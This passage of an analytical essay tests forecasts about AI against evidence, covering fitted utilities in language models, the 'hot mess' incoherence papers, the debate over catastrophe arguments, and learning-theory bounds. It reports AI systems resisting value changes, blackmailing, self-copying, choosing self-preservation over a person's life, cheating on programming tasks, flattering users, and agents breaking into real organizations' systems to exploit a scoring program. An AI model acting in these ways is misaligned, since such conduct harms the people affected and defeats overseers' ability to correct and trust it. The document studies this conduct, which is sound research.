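The prediction is that the system has stable values and stable estimates of likelihood, and multiplies one by the other. The multiplication is the most informative part to test, because people often do something else. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that most people they asked preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Anyone who multiplies value by probability has to rank the options the same way in both cases, because the second choice only divides both probabilities by four, which doesn't change which product is larger.

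A researcher could run a similar test on an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent would divide 100 hours of computing time between two projects, and the researcher would vary each project's payoff and chance of success. The results would support Yudkowsky if dividing both chances by the same number left the agent's ranking of the projects unchanged, and if weights estimated from half of its decisions predicted the other half. They would count against him if agents kept reversing their choices as people do, or changed their priorities when the researcher reworded the task, and capable agents did so as often as weak ones.

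The comparison between capable and weak agents matters because his prediction covers only systems that are already good at new problems. The argument that Bales examined, that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, is also about hypothetical systems with very general abilities. An inconsistent chatbot therefore doesn't refute either claim, but we can check whether present systems become more consistent as they become more capable.

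We also need a rival view with a different prediction. The obvious one is that language models imitate the people who wrote their training text. If so, they should copy those people's inconsistencies as well as their tastes.

The words "usually" and "roughly" are a further difficulty, because nobody said in 2021 how many exceptions would count as a failure.

### Utilities fitted to language models

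Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a trend. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then repeated each question with the options in the opposite order.

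The models didn't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers fitted utilities that vary randomly. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that a model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the same area under the normal curve as in the central limit theorem. If one outcome has an average utility of 1.0, another has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1. The model should then choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

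Shah showed that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if outcomes can be complete histories, but these researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance. The fit could therefore have failed, since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the utilities have only 1,000 adjustable numbers. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x) in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

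Another experiment comes closer to testing Yudkowsky's claim about multiplication. The researchers added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and measured the utility of each lottery as they did for any other outcome. They compared this with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models, also when the question gave no probabilities, such as when a model had to compare a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

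This test is more demanding than it looks because its utility scale came from how reliably a model chose one plain outcome over another, not from choices between lotteries as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Nothing guaranteed that lotteries would fit that scale. But a small average gap doesn't rule out reversals like those Kahneman and Tversky found, and language models have presumably learned from many textbooks that explain how to calculate an expected value.

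The researchers then asked whether models value some situations as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. One start might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If the good ending has a utility of 1 and the bad one 0, and nothing else matters, the starts should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which is evidence that their method doesn't find structure everywhere.

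One result fits the imitation view better. Researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different amount after a delay of one to 60 months. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbolic curve. On one such curve, for example, an amount A after t months is worth A/(1 + 0.1t) today. Hyperbolic curves also fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. People discount the future in roughly this way too, and it can make their plans inconsistent.

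| Choice | Value today of $1,000 | Value today of $1,150 two months later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now | $1,000 | $958 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 in a year | $455 | $479 | $1,150 |

Someone who discounts like this plans to wait for the larger amount but changes their mind once the smaller amount is available. Mazeika's team always offered the $1,000 immediately, so they didn't observe a reversal. But the curve implies one if the model applies it anew at each later date.

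Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. Someone who thought language models mostly imitate human writing would also have expected this convergence. The experiments are strong evidence against the view that these models' preferences are random. But since most people also consistently prefer a parrot to a catastrophe, the experiments are much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction over the imitation view.

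### Why consistent answers may not show consistent action

Yudkowsky's prediction is about how a system uses limited resources. Mazeika's team relied mainly on stated preferences, and a model's choice of "A" or "B" had no consequences.

They did ask some open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance with many paintings to choose from, but the fitted utilities still mispredicted nearly 40% of the answers, even though the model only had to name a painting.

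The researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options, which may also hide inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option would choose each option half the time, so the method would treat it as indifferent. Averaging is a sensible way to remove the effect of order from a survey, but an agent at work usually sees the options in only one order, and that order would determine what such a model chose.

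A model can also appear to have different preferences depending on the question. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that GPT-4o may deny this preference if asked directly. It is hard to know which answer, if either, would predict how it would distribute medical supplies.

A forced choice also cannot reveal the gaps in preferences that Thornley described. A model with no preference between A and B still has to pick one, and if it picks each half the time, it looks indifferent. Adding a dollar to one option, as in Thornley's example, could distinguish a gap from indifference.

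Mazeika's team also trained linear probes, which are simple statistical tools, to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the utilities fitted to the choices. This shows that the internal activity contains information about utility, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its decisions.

Some of the stated preferences bear on Yudkowsky's wider fears. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, as he would expect of a system with goals. But they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which he would not expect of a system that pursued its goals ruthlessly. Developers train assistants to give acceptable answers, however, so a model's answers about coercion are weak evidence of how it would act. The researchers say their results don't show that present models actively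 resist changes to their values.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to explain by a single goal. This is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he considered harms like industrial accidents or misinformation more likely than one misaligned AI taking control.

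His early evidence was a survey in which one group ranked animals, famous humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A commenter objected that this notion of coherence favours anything that responds simply to its surroundings, such as a thermostat. A large company pursues many more goals than a thermostat, but this doesn't make it less able to achieve them.

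Sohl-Dickstein and others then measured the errors of AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They expected a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal to show mostly bias, and a confused one to show mostly variance.

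Suppose a model writes a program many times and fails a particular test in 30% of its attempts. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the average squared error is 0.3. The average result is also 0.3, so bias² is 0.09, and the remaining 0.21 is variance. The error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 70%.

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

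The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions but more scattered errors on the hardest questions, although the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

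*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. One reason for caution is that harder questions take longer, so the length of the reasoning may only be a sign of difficulty. Hägele's team compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the long attempts were still much more scattered, though about equally accurate. But a model may also reason for longer because an attempt has started to go wrong. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4, so length by itself doesn't seem to be the cause.

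Averaging several answers to a question helped more. It divided the variance by the number of answers but did not change the bias. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 75% to 23%. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo one before trying again.

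These experiments test Sohl-Dickstein's prediction better than they test Yudkowsky's. A model that doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question may guess differently each time, but a person with very definite goals may do the same. Expected utility theory doesn't imply that an agent will make the same mistakes on every attempt.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM complained that the researchers had switched between their technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary one. In the comments, members of the team conceded that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They had measured only whether errors are consistent across attempts, not whether the errors within one attempt fit together.

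This matters most for rare misbehaviour. Suppose an agent is meant to stay inside its test environment, but in some fraction of runs it plans and carries out a break-in outside it.

| Runs with a break-in | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

An agent that does this in one run out of 20 scores 95%, whether it pursues its aim skilfully on that occasion or stumbles into the other system by accident. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

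In the comments on RobertM's post, the team replied that it would still be much better if a model's bad aims varied from run to run, because the runs would then be less likely to reinforce one another. That is true of harms that need many runs to work together, but it is less reassuring if a single run can do the damage.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly specified training objectives, where they worry that systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. They believe that their own tasks rewarded what the designers wanted.

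### The charge that the case for catastrophe is unfalsifiable

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if developers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, it will have preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone in pursuit of them. Two months later, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected that this theory makes no testable predictions. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and note that critics say their work will destroy the world. They therefore have an interest in the answer, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

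Barnett and his co-authors ask what the theory implies about AI systems that come before superintelligence. They don't demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but they say that if the theory implies nothing about earlier systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training didn't cover, and that we rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. They think the theory would most naturally predict such plots. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online material that a model's friendliness is poor evidence of its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly.

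The essay compares this answer to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Generosity would explain the cookies, but so would a plan to poison everyone, and without specific evidence we rightly ignore the second explanation. The comparison is right in one respect. If friendly behaviour is almost as probable with hidden motives as without them, it should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction. But we dismiss the poisoning theory because we know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. We have no comparable experience with advanced AI, and the two sides disagree about what to assume without it.

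Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill this gap by saying that most possible goals that would lead an AI to play a friendly role would turn out badly if a powerful AI pursued them. But "most" depends on how we count, as it did with the cube factory. Training also doesn't pick goals at random, so the claim needs evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

The essay's charge also contains a tension. If the theory predicts plots that we don't observe, it is false or at least in trouble, so it can't also be unfalsifiable. The charge is best understood as applying to two versions of the theory. The natural version fails, while a version which allows that systems may be hiding their plots or unable to plot survives but predicts nothing about present systems.

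S.K., who answered the essay passage by passage, defends the second reading by pointing out that no present model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. This follows from the theory, because an agent that chooses actions by their consequences has no reason to start a fight it will lose. But it also saves the theory by adding a premise, as astronomers did when they explained Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet. Astronomers could check their premise by looking for the planet, and they found Neptune. For similar support, Yudkowsky and Soares would need evidence of a model's hidden motives besides the behaviour those motives are meant to explain.

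Other defenders say that the argument has to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are much more capable. This may be a good reason to take precautions without direct evidence, but it doesn't make it reasonable to be confident in the premises, which are about how training affects real systems.

One of those premises is that developers don't get what they train for. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with the example of evolution, which selected people for having descendants yet gave them a taste for ice cream. Barnett and his co-authors reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing people learn during their lives. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think it is more like a child's upbringing, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will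 reliably come to condemn it too. S.K. answers that societies have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly without preventing it.

The difference between evolution and gradient descent weakens the analogy. But the upbringing example is about what people think is wrong, while S.K.'s is about what they do. A language model that has learned to condemn cheating might still cheat, just as a model's survey answers might not match its actions.

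### "Alien" and "human" drives

Barnett and his co-authors found the nearest thing to empirical evidence for the book in its online appendix. Yudkowsky and Soares list six observations there and say that they look just as an "alien drives" theory predicts:

1. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail, schemed, wrote self-copying programs and left itself messages.
2. Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a fictional scenario that Anthropic had designed.
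3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
4. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. They conclude that the list supports a "human drives" theory instead, and add that such behaviour is rare.

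Each side compares the alien theory with a rival that suits its case. Yudkowsky and Soares contrasted it with the view that it is easy to make AI nice. The six observations do count against that view, even though people commit blackmail too. They count much less against an explanation based on human drives, which Yudkowsky and Soares did not consider in that comparison. S.K. adds that human drives would not be very reassuring, since human societies have committed genocide.

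S.K. also gives a better example of alien behaviour. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to spread messages about it, and S.K. says that two Claude models share this interest. Few people would do that. But spirals are also common in mystical writing, which language models have learned from, so a supporter of the human-drives theory could also count this example as evidence. Neither side said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien.

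Flattery helps a little in distinguishing the theories. S.K. cites an investigation of chatbots and psychosis in which Kimi K2 was the model least likely to encourage delusions. Its developers had relied on tasks with checkable answers and on the model's criticism of its own work, instead of training it to please users. If training for approval produces flattery and other training produces less of it, then training affects behaviour fairly predictably, which favours Barnett's side on this point. However, the models differ in many other ways, and predictability is not reassuring if developers reward the wrong behaviour.

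### The unauthorized actions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computer systems of real organizations during security tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated an attack involving hundreds of OpenAI's agents. It reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring program worked.

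Some of the incidents may reveal little about motives. Anthropic said that its tests were misconfigured, so a model may have attacked a real target that it mistook for part of the exercise. The attack that METR investigated is more informative, and several people had made relevant predictions before it happened.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that the preferences of a mature AI would be practically impossible to predict and very unlikely to match ours. An attack that nobody asked for is consistent with this, but the passage is about mature AI and doesn't imply that agents would break into other companies by 2026. If no agent had done so, Yudkowsky and Soares could have said that the systems weren't capable enough yet. The attack fits badly with S.K.'s defence of the theory, in which an AI that can't win has no reason to reveal itself.

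Barnett and his co-authors wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems. One of their two examples was reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Attacking a scoring program is similar. They also expected AI to pass through a stage in which it could resist control in some circumstances but not others, and they expected people to notice and correct problems during that stage. Developers did notice the attacks, but the attacks came after years of the testing and patching that Barnett and his co-authors credit with making models controllable. Nobody knows yet whether the latest corrections will work.

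So both sides can claim a partial success. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cheating on programming tasks, so they too knew of the precedent. If the attack was 1.5 times as probable on one side's theory as on the other's, someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give the favoured one a probability of 60%. Even a ratio of 1.5 would be hard to defend, because neither side had said how often such attacks would happen or how serious they would be.

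The attack conflicts more clearly with *The Hot Mess of AI*, in which Hägele's team had predicted in January 2026 that advanced systems would probably fail "in inconsistent ways that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". Hundreds of agents working together on a break-in don't fit that description well. The team's exception for badly specified objectives may apply, if training had rewarded high scores however the agents got them. We also rarely hear about agents that fail in a muddled way, because they rarely get into another company's network, so one organized attack is compatible with thousands of muddled failures. And because the agents exchanged messages, the attack doesn't provide the independent attempts needed to measure error-incoherence.

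These events mostly don't test Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction. Nobody varied the value or the likelihood of the outcomes, so we can't tell whether the agents multiplied the two. The attack is evidence against the view that trained models would never pursue a result by means nobody had suggested, but Barnett and his co-authors hadn't claimed that.

The two sides could still disagree about something observable. Developers could retrain the agents with scoring programs that the agents can't exploit, then put them in unfamiliar environments. If we get what we train for, unauthorized actions should become rare there too. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the agents should show other aims that nobody intended, and more capable agents should pursue those aims more effectively. Both sides could publish the rates they expect before the test.

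## Theorems about learning as forecasts of what AI can do

People have based forecasts about AI on theorems about learning as well as on expected utility theory. Computer scientists have proved theorems about how many examples a program needs to learn from, for instance, and about which languages it can learn. People have inferred from these theorems that very large neural networks would do badly on new data, or that no machine could learn a language from correct sentences alone. Such forecasts have fared badly, though the theorems are still true.

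### Generalization bounds

A program that learns from examples generalizes if it does about as well on new examples as on the ones it trained on. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits the difference. Around 1970, the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved bounds based on what we now call the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side, it is 3. Lines can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but any four points have at least one labelling that no line can produce.

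Suppose a class has VC dimension d, and somebody draws n training examples independently from one source, with n at least as large as d. In one version of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n).

The bound holds whatever the source of the examples. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term has these values:

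| VC dimension | Largest gap between test and training error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 33 percentage points |
| 50,000 | 130 percentage points |

No classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time, so the last row guarantees nothing. Researchers call such a bound vacuous.

Large networks need even more data for such a guarantee. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained Inception, a network with 1,649,402 parameters (adjustable numbers), on the 50,000 training photographs of a standard collection. A network's VC dimension, d, is typically at least about as large as its number of parameters. If we set d to 1.65 million, we would need about 1.4 billion labelled photographs to guarantee a gap of no more than 10 points.

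It was natural to forecast from this that such a network would overfit badly, and the forecast had some mathematical support. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) notes that a program can learn a class under every distribution of examples only if the class has a finite VC dimension. If d is much larger than n, any learner will do badly on some distribution. But the forecast also assumed that real photographs resemble that worst case, which the theorem doesn't imply. The network classified 85.75% of new photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories, even though Zhang's team had switched off two standard protections against overfitting.

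Zhang's team then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | 1,649,402 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |

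The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. On a larger dataset, with more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of them.

These results don't contradict the VC bound, since an error of 90% is below 130%. But they show that the bound can't explain why the networks succeed on true labels. The network and training method were the same for true and random labels, so nothing that depends only on those can explain the difference. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the random labels are also evidence against the idea that training effectively considers only simple classifiers, which would make the true VC dimension small. A simple class couldn't have fitted those labels.

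In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As researchers add parameters to a model, its test error first falls and then rises, peaking at about the size where the model can just fit all its training data. The usual warnings about overfitting cover only this part of the pattern. Beyond the peak, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

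The student's spring measurements show how this can happen. The five-number curve is at the peak because only one such curve passes through all five points, and it forecast an absurd 17.1 cm for the sixth weight. With more adjustable numbers, infinitely many curves pass through the points, and the forecast depends on which one we choose. The curve that bends least overall forecasts 12.6 cm, close to the 12.1 cm in the example. Zhang and colleagues show that, in linear models, the usual training method similarly settles on a fit with small weights. They add that this doesn't explain why some kinds of network generalize better than others.

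Newer bounds measure how short a description a trained model has, instead of counting what its class could fit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a simple one. If a computer can reconstruct the classifier from K bits, in a code chosen before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

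With 50,000 examples, a classifier that fits into 8,000 bits has a gap of at most 24 points. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories can't fit into so few bits, because anyone with the photographs could use it to recover the labels, and almost every such list of labels needs about 166,000 bits. The bound for that network is 107 points, which correctly guarantees nothing. So this kind of bound can distinguish the two cases that Zhang's experiment compared.

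Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds, the opposite of what one would expect from their parameter counts. But the compressed models wrote poor text. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token (a word or part of a word), rather than each document, as a data point, which let them compress the models less severely. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as Meta's LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

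This is real progress, but researchers have to train a model before they can find out how far it compresses, and they already knew that these models predict text well. The bounds also cover only predicting text like the training text, so we can't use them to determine whether a model can do a particular job.

### No free lunch

Suppose a program is given the labels of three photographs, each "cat" or "dog", and has to guess the label of a fourth. There are 16 ways to label all four. Whatever the first three labels are, two of the 16 ways agree with them: one labels the fourth photograph "cat" and the other labels it "dog". If all 16 are equally probable, every method of guessing is right half the time.

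The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a general version, called a no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the data, every learning method gets 50% of unseen yes-or-no cases right. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose learning algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on specific domains.

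Getting from the theorem to this advice requires assuming that all labellings are equally probable. On that assumption, we can learn nothing about the fourth photograph from three photographs of cats, or from any other experience. A method designed for one domain would also average 50%, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to a general one. Anyone who recommends tailored methods must believe that real problems have some structure, in which case the uniform average doesn't describe them. As with the cube factory, spreading probability evenly over the possibilities is a substantive choice.

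Goldblum and colleagues tested this choice much as Pearson tested Weldon's dice. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. Under the uniform assumption, a string can be compressed by at least k bits with probability at most 2^(1−k), or about one in half a million for 20 bits. Trained networks compressed the labels of real data sets by far more than 20 bits, so the team rejected the uniform model with extremely high confidence.

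The team also found that OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and that even language models with random, untrained parameters did so to some extent. Networks designed for photographs did well on tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements, which have no spatial structure. Engineers in many fields have also replaced specialized programs with the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The no-free-lunch argument had led people to expect roughly the reverse.

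No single network can learn everything. Another no-free-lunch theorem, which needs no uniform average, states that for every learner there is some task at which it does badly and another learner succeeds. But the theorem doesn't identify a task that anyone cares about. The record of transformers' successes is also partly a result of selection, since researchers tend to publish and build on what works.

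### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold published a theorem about learning languages. One of his aims was to formalize how children acquire language, according to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025). In his model, a learner receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time and, after each sentence, guesses the language from a list of candidates. All the sentences are correct, and nobody tells the learner whether its guesses are right. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is always right.

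Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The idea fits into a small example. Let the sentences be "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. One candidate language contains all of them, and for each number n, another contains only the n shortest. An opponent then chooses the examples:

1. Repeat "a" until the learner guesses the language that contains only "a". If it never does, it has failed on that language.
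2. Repeat "aa" until the learner guesses the language with two sentences.
3. Continue in the same way with "aaa" and every longer sentence.

If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it fails on a finite language. If it never gets stuck, the examples eventually include every sentence of the infinite language, and the learner fails on that language because it keeps returning to finite guesses. Examples labelled as incorrect would solve the problem, because the learner could guess the infinite language until somebody told it that, say, "aaaa" was wrong. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes this difference between learning from correct examples only and learning from both correct and incorrect ones.

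Many linguists thought that children hear almost only correct sentences and rarely get useful corrections. Some concluded from Gold's theorem that children must be born with much of their grammar, which suggested that a machine without such knowledge couldn't learn a language from text. Gold was more cautious, and suggested that human languages might form a smaller class than the one in his theorem, that children might receive corrections nobody had noticed, or that the order of the sentences they hear might help.

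*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that language models have since learned to write new, well-formed sentences from correct examples alone. It calls the claim that infants learn only from such examples "now-contentious".

This success refutes the forecast about machines but not the theorem. Gold required the learner to identify any language in the collection exactly, even if an opponent chose the order of the examples. A language model only has to be approximately right about languages that people speak, and no opponent arranges its training text to mislead it.

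The models' success doesn't show how children learn either. A child hears perhaps tens of millions of words before starting school, while developers train large models on trillions. Networks may also have built-in preferences that explain some of what linguists attributed to innate grammar. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested for such preferences in 2024 by training small language models on English and on scrambled versions of it that no human community would speak. The models learned English more easily.

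In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's opponent but required the learner only to produce new sentences in the language, not to name it. They proved that one algorithm eventually succeeds for any list of infinite languages, even an infinitely long list. Suppose the language contains either all strings of letters or only those of even length. After any number of even-length examples, a learner can't be sure which it is. But it can keep producing new even-length strings forever, because they belong to both languages.

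Taking this as the explanation of why language models work would repeat the earlier mistake, this time by being too optimistic. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may produce sentences from only a narrow part of the language, and their theorem doesn't imply that it will succeed within a reasonable time. *Language Generation* (2025) shows that for context-free languages, a standard class in the study of grammar, no computable formula can bound how many examples a learner needs, even when the list of candidates is finite.

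### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest of these forecasts. It claims to prove that machine learning cannot produce human-like AI in a feasible amount of time, and concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

The team imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs a program that responds to situations as a person might, and it only has to do so slightly more often than chance, which is 5% if people might respond in 5 of 100 possible ways. The team calls this problem AI-by-Learning.

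Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies yes-or-no examples and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every case right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that this is intractable, which means, roughly, that the work grows out of control as the cases get longer. Van Rooij's team argues as follows:

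1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error at the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly. Her method could succeed on human behaviour and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess.

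Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, also shows that the argument would rule out things machines can already do. The mathematics doesn't refer to human beings, so we can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The same proof would then show that machines can't learn to classify those photographs, though they have done so since 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

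Van Rooij's team says its result is a lower bound on the real difficulty because Dr. Ingenia has ideal conditions. Guerzhoy replies that the team made her task easier in some ways but also made it harder by requiring her to learn from arbitrary sources. He says they proved only that some quickly computable patterns are unlearnable, which researchers have known since the 1980s. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. It remains conceivable that human behaviour is intractable to learn, but proving this would require a precise mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has.

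The forecast also fits poorly with present systems. According to van Rooij's team, existing AI fails even the low standard in the theorem. But chance performance in written conversation is close to zero, because almost no random string of letters is something a person would write. Language models regularly produce replies that a person might have written. The team could answer that intractability concerns how the work grows as situations become more complex, so success in short conversations isn't a counterexample. That is correct, but it means the theorem alone can't show what engineers will fail to build within a few decades.

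Van Rooij and colleagues say their theorem fits the observation that AI systems seem human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. They add that anyone who finds a system very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. No result could count against the theorem if failed tests support it and passed tests only show that the tests were too easy.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, examines other arguments that language models have fundamental limits. He finds that many of them are claims about what models can learn from a feasible amount of data, including some that seem to be about what machines can compute at all. He also argues that if producing beings with human-level language were intractable, it would be an astonishing accident that a physical process on Earth did so. This is reasonable as a claim about producing such beings in general,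 but evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so his point doesn't settle whether Dr. Ingenia's approach would succeed.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured pattern in how an AI model's error changes with its size, data or computing power. In Giere's terms it is a hypothesis about real systems, not a theorem, and we can judge it by its predictions, as astronomers judged Newton's law.

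For language models, the usual measure of error is the loss. If a model gave the next token in a text a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over many tokens. A common scaling law has the form

loss = c + a × C^(−b),

where C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are numbers that researchers fit to the results of small runs. Here is an invented example:

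| Computing power | Loss | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | measured |
| 10 | 1.80 | measured |
| 100 | 1.64 | measured |
| 1,000,000 | 1.26 | forecast |

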